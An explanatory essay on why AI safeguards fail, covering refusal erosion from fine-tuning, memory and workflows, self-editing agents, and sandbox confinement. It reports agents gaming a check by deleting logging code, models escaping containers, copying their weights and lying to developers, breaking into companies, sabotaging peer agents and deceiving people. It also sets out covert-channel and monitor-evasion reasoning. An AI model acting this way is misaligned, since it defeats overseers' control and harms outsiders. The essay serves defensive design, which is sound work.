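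Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports an experiment that used ten synthetic examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Harmful requests normally produce activations along certain directions associated with refusing. As training went on, those activations weakened and attacks succeeded more often, both with LoRA and with a second fine-tuning method. The experiment used a single small model, so ten isn't a general threshold, but it is a tiny amount of data compared with what went into training the refusals.

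Researchers have several explanations for this fragility. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, and that models easily revert towards what they learned from their much larger original training data. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that some of the same model components are involved in both refusal and hallucination, so when fine-tuning on a new task suppresses hallucinations, it also weakens refusals. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them an update unrelated to safety could damage it.

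Screening the training data is only a partial defence. A filter can remove openly harmful examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes that harmless-looking examples that weaken safety are much harder to detect.

In these experiments people chose the training data, but Shao and colleagues tested models that had generated their own. With a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and then learns by solving them. Every model they tested became less safe after training on its own data, and they found that this could happen even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so a company that compared each version only with the previous one might never see a drop large enough to worry about.

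Several of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which haven't had the usual refusal training, so they had less safe behavior to lose. But a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had been through refusal training also became less safe after learning from AI-generated environments and tasks. When Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute-Zero models with extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training.

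Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer and sets its own training tasks based on its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked the phishing links. An allowlist that left out the phishing sites would have blocked them before and after training.

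### Notes, tools and workflows

An agent can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a standard set of programming problems three times and write down the strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

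The comparison doesn't show whether the particular strategies caused the drop or whether any prompt full of coding advice would have. Either way, testing the model without its notes would have given a badly misleading result. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised refusals to 66.9%, but about three-quarters of the drop remained.

Memory can also change how an agent does ordinary work. In a simulated customer service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score, which had been stable for about 50 rounds, fell sharply by round 60. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each point, so the timing is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. A semantic guardrail would have to judge whether each refund was deserved. A payment system with a fixed daily limit would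 cap the loss whatever the agent's notes contained, although the agent could still waste the full amount.

In a related test, the team gave agents in sales, service, medicine and finance made-up memories of past experiences that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Without the memories, no model took an unsafe action. With them, models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and a warning in the prompt reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, these figures show how far bad memories can change behaviour, but not how often agents would form them.

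New tools bring someone else's code into the system. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the samples. When the team told that model to check for dangers first, it refused 69.0%, so most of its failures came from not checking. The 31% it still accepted would run with whatever access the agent had. Where a new tool runs is therefore very important, because a tool inside the sandbox can misuse only what the agent could already reach.

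In the most surprising case, an automatic method spent 20 rounds improving how a group of model calls solved programming problems. The resulting design, which looked harmless, made three attempts and had a final step choose or combine the best. But the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to choose detailed answers, so it could choose a harmful answer over a cautious one.

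Repeated attempts may explain the size of the drop. If three independent attempts each refuse 36.3% of the time and the final step selects any answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three do, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. That is close to the measured 5.6%, though real attempts at the same question are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. The drop required no retraining or outside attacker, since the workflow itself retried every refusal as a persistent attacker would.

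### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on self-editing agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

The system began with one simple coding agent, built around a fixed language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive. That agent examined logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and edited its own Python code to add it. The system then tested the new version on programming problems and kept it in the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be chosen, but any agent in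 the archive could be, because a change that looks useless at first may support a better one later.

The scores of Zhang and colleagues' agents rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a step that made several attempts and chose the best, much like the workflow that removed refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their agents also refused less.

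The gains also carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search. The original agent then solved 19% of problems, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. This threefold difference came entirely from the code surrounding the model, so a safety test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone would have missed it.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and found no sign of malicious behaviour. The model weights never changed, and the agents couldn't edit the procedure that selected and tested them. But one side experiment shows how an agent can defeat a test it can't edit.

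Zhang and colleagues wanted to fix a fault in which the model's output falsely reported tool use, typically by including results of software tests that had never been run. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to its record whenever it used a real tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents, because agents that could see them gamed the score more often. They also told the agents not to change the markers.

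One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the code that logged the markers. With no markers to find, the check detected no false tool use, although the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing false tool use.

The agent couldn't edit the checking functions, so that part of the check satisfied the rule that the modified system can't write to the enforcer. But the check relied on evidence from code that the agent could edit. A check needs a program and sources of information that the agent can't alter. In this case, the sandbox could have recorded each tool call where the tool ran. Guillotine's ports would allow the same kind of recording for devices.

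The selection process makes this sort of failure worse. An agent that cheats on the test gets a high score, which makes it more likely to become a parent. If escaping from a sandbox ever raised an agent's score, selection would favour descendants of the agents that escaped, even though nobody had asked for that and no agent had planned it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can edit that procedure too. Their median score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's, so being able to edit the procedure brought no clear advantage in programming.

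It helped more in other fields. Hyperagents that had practised on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then had 50 rounds to create an agent for marking mathematics. Their best agents typically reached 63% accuracy, while hyperagents without the practice typically stayed at zero. The starting agent scored zero partly because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of this gain came from learning the right format. Still, transferring only the improvement procedure gave nearly all the benefit, which suggests the system had become better at improving agents.

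Hyperagents added several features to themselves, including a lasting memory of what had worked, which nobody had built in. A company might therefore approve an agent that edits code and later find that it also has a memory, with the effects on refusals that Shao and colleagues measured.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the model's weights fixed in these experiments, and in the main ones the agents couldn't change how the system tested them or chose parent agents. They say this helped with safety but limited how fully the system could modify itself. The agents ran in Docker containers with restricted network access. These containers share the host's kernel, which may be adequate for today's experimental agents but is weak protection against an agent that becomes much better at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues warn that their safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as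 such systems improve.

Other designs leave less time for checking than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each version before building on it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools for itself while it works on a software problem. When an agent modifies itself during a task, the new version is already working before anyone can review it, and only limits that were in place from the start apply.

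### Successors and the code that confines them

A model can influence its successor by supplying training data or by writing the software that trains and runs the new model. Researchers have tested successors less thoroughly than agents that edit themselves. *Safety Offset Learning* cites research in which one model's behavioural traits passed to another through training data that seemed unrelated to those traits. If that happens in practice, reading the data may not reveal what the successor will learn from it. Confining the old model doesn't help much here, because the company deliberately takes the data out of the sandbox.

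The software is a more immediate concern. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's own figure counts code of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's sandboxes, proxies and monitors Claude wrote. But when Claude writes that much of the code, keeping its work out of all of them would take a deliberate policy.

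An agent that can't change its sandbox may still be confined by code that the same model wrote in an earlier session as a programmer. The sandbox would then satisfy the rule against the model writing to it while it is in use, but not over its whole history. The code could contain a flaw even if the model never intended one. The established isolation software Anthropic used held up better than the traffic control it built itself, which is a reason to be suspicious of new confinement code whether a person or a model writes it.

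The amount of code also affects how much people can check. Suppose one change in 1,000 to the confinement software introduces a flaw that an agent could exploit, and reviewers catch 90% of those flaws. With 1,000 changes a year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. If AI raises the number of changes to 10,000, the chance rises to 63%, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

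AI can also help review code, but a model may overlook the same mistakes when reviewing that it made when programming. It might also overlook them when attacking the confinement, which would provide some protection until a better model replaces it. A company could reduce this risk by having people write the confinement code, or at least by barring a model from changing the software that will confine it or its successor. Either rule would slow development, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to make exceptions.

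Formal proof is a promising alternative because it doesn't depend on trusting the programmer. A small program can check a proof, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote it. Models could therefore do most of the laborious work that has kept verified software rare. People would still have to write the specification, or at least understand it, since a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. They would also have to protect the proof checker from the models whose work it checks.

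## Which harms each kind of safeguard stops, and how they combine

Confinement software, even when fully proven correct, stops only the harms that require access it blocks. A guardrail may not stop someone from stealing a model's weights from a server, because the thief may never send the model a prompt for the guardrail to check.

| Harm | Semantic guardrail | Confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions given as text | Main defence, because the harm lies in the meaning | Very little, because the answer leaves through a channel that has to stay open |
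| Data theft | Catches some suspicious transfers but misses disguised ones | Main defence, except against theft through an approved route |
| Copying of weights | May discourage the model, but not a human thief | Main defence until a copy gets out, and none afterwards |
| Attacks on outside systems | May refuse, but hacking tests often run without it | Main defence if the agent can do its job offline |
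| Damage inside a permitted workspace | Can question a destructive command | Keeps the damage inside the workspace |
| Manipulation of people | Can flag threats and lies, but honest-looking persuasion is hard to distinguish from advice | Can limit who reads the output, how much of it and how fast |
| Harmful instructions passed between agents | Can screen messages, but an instruction may look like ordinary work | Can remove channels and limit what the receiving agent can reach |

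### Good and bad uses of the same permission

CoSAI (2026), a coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, describes a consumer agent built on Claude that cancelled a stranger's reservation, without being asked, while booking a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking service, which didn't check who owned a reservation, so it didn't have to escape any confinement. CoSAI calls this a failure of authority. The agent's permissions limited which functions it could call but not whose bookings it could change.

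A more precise permission, letting customers cancel only their own bookings, would have protected the stranger's place without anyone having to judge the agent's reasons. But the agent could still have cancelled its own user's booking by mistake. The service receives the same request whether or not the user wants the cancellation, so no permission can block only the unwanted ones. A guardrail that uses the user's instructions to check the request might catch the mistake.

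Agents can do more damage in a workspace they share. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents on one virtual machine each had to move the same software to a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Sometimes an agent asked for human help, but in other runs the agents disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and wrote self-replicating malware. The virtual machine's outer boundary didn't prevent this damage because everything the agents attacked was inside it. Separate virtual machines would have kept the agents apart. Backups they couldn't reach would have let people undo the damage even if nobody had recognised it in time.

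Guardrails have a different weakness, because testing them can't establish that an action will never happen. If a guardrail blocks all of n independent test attacks, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the 720 failed prompt injections in Trajectory Labs' test of Claude, that limit would be about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but many were repeats, so the real limit is higher. To show that a miss rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million independent attacks without a miss. An engineer who wants to be sure that an agent can't delete a file can instead put the file on a machine the agent has no connection to.

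Confinement offers no comparable protection against dangerous text. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats network limits and protected files as mandatory for coding agents, but leaves the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. A company can restrict access to people it has vetted, but if the chatbot is open to the public, only a guardrail can distinguish a chemistry lesson from a recipe for a poison.

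### Theft, copied weights and attacks on outsiders

Confinement works best when an agent never needs the thing it might steal. Anthropic points out that passwords and keys that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the threat is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. The customer file is harder to protect because the complaints agent has to read it. The company could give the agent one customer's record at a time, so that a theft would expose one person instead of everybody.

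Weights are more like passwords, since an agent rarely needs to read its own weights. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a container during a test and emailed a researcher. A simulated user had told it to escape and send a message, but the model also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. As CoSAI notes, the weights were on a separate system, and the model did not reach them or any of Anthropic's internal services.

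A copied model would be harder to deal with than an escaped agent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access, but a copy on an unknown machine might be impossible to find or shut off (Fortune, 2026). Refusal training does not reliably prevent copying. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server, then lied about it to researchers posing as its developers.

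Several attacks on outsiders in 2026 happened because a boundary that people assumed existed was missing. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies after a testing partner mistakenly left an environment connected to the internet. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the model tried to access money without permission. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company because of a similar mistake.

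An air gap would have prevented all of these if someone had confirmed that it was in place. CoSAI recommends testing a sandbox's restrictions before every run.

### People as a channel

An air-gapped model can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments are the usual evidence that such a model could persuade someone to release it. In 2002 he played the AI in two text conversations with volunteers who were confident they would not let it out, but both did. He later played three more games for larger sums and won one.

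Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check whether his arguments would work on a trained operator guarding a real system. The volunteers had little at stake beyond a bet. But the "AI" was a human, and a machine might be more persuasive.

Evidence on machine persuasion is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did.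 The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage over the debaters depended on how much it could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about 51 words every 92 seconds, its lead over debaters who had practised against the AI fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

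A limit on the speed and length of an AI's messages is a form of confinement, because it applies regardless of what the words mean. The slowed AI sent roughly 27 bits a second, counting 8 bits a character, and would need more than 9,000 years to leak a terabyte of weights at that rate. Yet it kept about 70% of the persuasive effect it had without the limit, and was still about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

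Moving a stranger's opinion on policy by a few points is still much less than getting an operator to break a security rule. The participants weren't guarding anything, so the study doesn't show how well people resist persuasion when resisting is their job.

Agents have also deceived people without a long argument. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, with some posting under a name almost identical to an administrator's. In a security test at the AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to try to trick real people.

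One precaution is to give the people who talk to a model no password, key or vote that could release it. Even if the model completely convinces one of them, that person can't release it, though they might convince a colleague who can. This precaution doesn't protect people from bad medical or financial advice, which a confined model can still give them.

### Messages between agents

An AI agent can also receive a harmful instruction from another agent. The first agent finds the instruction in material it reads and passes it on as an ordinary task. The second treats the request as trusted and carries out a command it might have refused from an unfamiliar source. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated this on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase and others. Another researcher, Markus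 Vervier, thinks this is just prompt injection. Google fixed the flaw in its tool, which had a severity score of 8 out of 10, by restricting the addresses the tool could contact. This fix works even if no agent recognises the instruction as harmful.

Anthropic could have spread such an instruction by accident. After its phishing exercise in February, staff posted the successful prompt in an internal chat. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

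Agents can influence each other without giving instructions. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at the security company Check Point. An agent had to complete a finance report, but its instructions barred it from the folder containing a file it needed. Before each step, it read updates that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates. When teammates argued for opening the folder, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. But when the agent saw teammates reverse course, violations rose from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight. In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate as its reason.

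The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because Check Point sells security products and tuned the task so that the agent started out undecided. The pattern still counts against message filters, because the harmful messages looked like a colleague's progress report. Messages that openly urged a violation, which are the easiest to catch, did no harm. The ban on the folder was only an instruction. A file permission that denied the agent's account access would have kept the violation rate at zero, regardless of what the teammates did.

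Permissions are less effective when agents can combine them. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer file but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the file. If they can exchange messages, they can email the file to a thief. The company could allow only short status messages between them, but *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting the amount of information doesn't necessarily limit the harm.

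Lampson's covert channels were tolerable at low rates partly because an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact first. An AI agent can choose which fact to leak. If two agents both understand that the damaging question is whether a certain customer has a certain illness, one can send the other the answer in a single bit.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a small leak guarantees a small harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

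- The sender isn't strategic.
- The agents lack the common knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of that fact, meaning the average information its answer contains.

For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability q, the entropy is

H = −q·log₂q − (1−q)·log₂(1−q) bits.

If 1% of customers have the illness, H is about 0.08 bits. A limit of 1 bit a second would protect a 10-megabyte customer file for years, but it could leak one customer's diagnosis in a second. To meet the entropy condition, the designer would have to nearly close the channel. Schroeder de Witt's argument is theoretical, and it doesn't show how often today's agents would settle on such a code without anyone noticing. In practice, it means designers should also limit what the receiving agent can do with the bit.

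### The dispute over sandboxing

After the incidents of 2026, security experts disagreed about whether sandboxing had failed or companies had implemented it badly. Green has raised the concern that isolated agents can still influence each other through permitted messages. The July attack only partly supports this, because OpenAI's agents coordinated through a package store that nobody had meant them to use for messages. Green also cites more relevant evidence from OpenAI that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, which are planted instructions that get each agent to pass them on, though he adds that nobody has yet seen one outside testing. Check Point's experiment also supports his concern about how agents behave, but it doesn't show that messages can defeat a limit on access.

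Rob Whiteley, whose company Coder sells infrastructure for running agents, calls the escape "a red herring". In TechRadar, he argues that many sandboxes are poorly built and that the July incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. He tries to score OpenAI's sandbox on seven layers but can't score most of them, because the public disclosures he used left out too much, including file access and resource limits. He gives the network boundary 2 out of 4 and credential handling 0 or 1.

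That evidence is thin for such a confident claim, but OpenAI's technical report supports much of it. The sandbox was connected to the internet through the package service, which still had a publicly known flaw after it was rebuilt. CoSAI also describes a test in which models got around a hardened sandbox because its builders had made a mistake that Linux's documentation had warned about for a decade. Newer models in the same test didn't find the mistake, and CoSAI considers this consistent with an effect of safety training.

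The September episode is harder for Whiteley to explain. A better configuration would have closed the route through the lookup service, but if a wealthy laboratory can't find the right configuration just after a public failure, most companies probably won't either. Whiteley's answer also would not help the stranger at the gym. Sabin (2026) notes in *Forget the sandbox* that agents often need outside tools, data and networks, and can take unintended actions with them without breaking out.

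It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the failure was due to bad construction. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens called the laboratories' explanations plausible but said the public didn't have enough detail to verify them fully. He also said that sandboxes needed strengthening. As a designer of Guillotine, he has an interest in that conclusion, but he published the design a year before the incidents.

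Anthropic uses the environment to set a hard limit on damage and treats safeguards in the model as a further layer. Its phishing exercise is good evidence for putting the environment first. Anthropic also says the model layer has to "pick up the slack" where environmental defences aren't available, but in two of its other cases the model layer failed to do this. In the theft through Cowork's approved address, the environment let the data out and the model followed the thief's instructions. In the three break-ins, the boundary was missing and the models' safeguards didn't stop them from attacking.

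Yampolskiy doubts that superintelligent programs can be confined long term. Flawed software sandboxes have failed to contain today's models, which is consistent with his doubt but can't confirm it, because those models aren't superintelligent. In one of his examples, an AI sends hidden signals in Morse code using its processor's cooling fan. An engineer can block that channel by taking away the AI's control of the fan. But it is unclear whether anyone could find every such channel before a superintelligence did, and Lampson was already doubtful about far simpler programs.

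### When one cause defeats both layers

Suppose guardrails miss 5% of harmful attempts and confinement fails to stop 1%. Out of 100,000 attempts, 1,000 get past confinement. If the failures are independent, guardrails miss 50 of those, so both layers fail 0.05% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of the 1,000 confinement failures have a cause that also defeats the guardrail. Those 100 attempts get through, and the guardrail misses 5% of the other 900, which is 45. The total is 145, or 0.145% of all attempts, nearly three times the 50 that would get through if the guardrail missed 5% of all 1,000.

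More generally, if confinement fails at rate c, a share s of its failures also defeats the guardrail, and the guardrail misses a fraction g of the rest, both layers fail at the rate

c × [s + (1−s)g].

A guardrail ten times as good, with g at 0.5%, would reduce the joint rate only from 0.145% to about 0.105%. Keeping the original guardrail and halving the share of common causes would reduce it to about 0.098%. Once both layers are fairly good, making them independent can therefore be more useful than improving either one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail, similarly points out that techniques with identical weaknesses would add no protection to each other.

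Both layers could plausibly fail together if they rely on the same detector. If Guillotine used one detector to filter a model's answers and to decide when to restrict its ports, an attack that evaded the detector would get past both safeguards. The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models* describes a design in which a virtual machine has one narrow exit and another agent inspects every outgoing message. This is a sensible way to combine the layers, but if the inspector is a copy of the agent it inspects, the same wording may mislead both. Both layers could also fail together if one administrator can change the network rules and the classifier's settings, since a thief would need only that person's password.

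A management decision can also weaken both kinds of safeguard at once. OpenAI acknowledges that its models operated under "reduced safeguards" in July, so the runs that put the most strain on the confinement also had the least other protection if it failed. OpenAI's technical report lists independence between security controls among its lessons.

Multiplying the failure rates makes sense only for harms that either layer could stop. Suppose a tenth of harmful attempts ask for dangerous text, which confinement doesn't affect. The guardrail alone misses 5% of those. Even if the layers are independent for everything else, the overall failure rate is

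0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.545%,

almost 11 times the figure for two layers. Better confinement could hardly reduce it.

### What confinement costs

Confinement can make an agent more useful as well as less. Anthropic says people can supervise an agent less closely when its boundary is tight, and the company offers programmers a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. But confinement makes an agent less useful when it needs something outside the boundary. An air-gapped agent that handles complaints could draft replies, but somebody would have to carry the complaints in and the replies out.

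Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, told Sabin that an "on-off" knob won't solve the problem. His team is working on finer control over access and on separate AI systems that watch for unauthorised actions. Finer control keeps the agent more useful, but it gives people more rules to get wrong.

Companies may also choose too little confinement because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose an agent's attack would cost its victims $50 million, and stricter confinement would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected harm by $450,000 a year. If the company had to pay only a tenth of the damages, it would save $45,000 a year and have no financial reason to spend more than that on the stricter confinement.

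An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposes that models capable of cyberattacks start out disconnected by default. For models that stay connected, InfoCom reports, the signatories want permissions to reflect how unpredictable the models are. They also ask for international containment standards, public reports when safeguards fail, and more alignment research to make models more predictable. Starting from an air gap makes developers justify each connection, but they still have to judge when a connection is worth the risk.

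### Models that anyone can download

All these methods work only if whoever runs the model wants to confine it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a sandbox. In April, Bengio warned that users could also remove the guardrails companies build into open models (Fortune, 2026).

Physical confinement does little to stop people from misusing a model they have downloaded, because the confinement is part of a building or machine and doesn't come with the weights. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox during testing and copied the answers to its test from a public website. The testers can build a better sandbox, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 to attack other people's computers won't use one.

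Hardware still restricts who can run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Limits built into chips could therefore affect open models too, since users need chips to run them. But such limits mostly exist as designs, the chips already in use don't have them, and smaller models need far less hardware.

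There is a security argument for open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and 48 other companies have formed an alliance to promote them, and Information Age quotes Nvidia's claim that they "democratise defensive capabilities". They can also make strict confinement easier for a careful user. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers behind an air gap, which it can't do with a model that is available only over the internet. The air gap protects patients' records, but it doesn't protect anybody from someone else who runs the same model without one.
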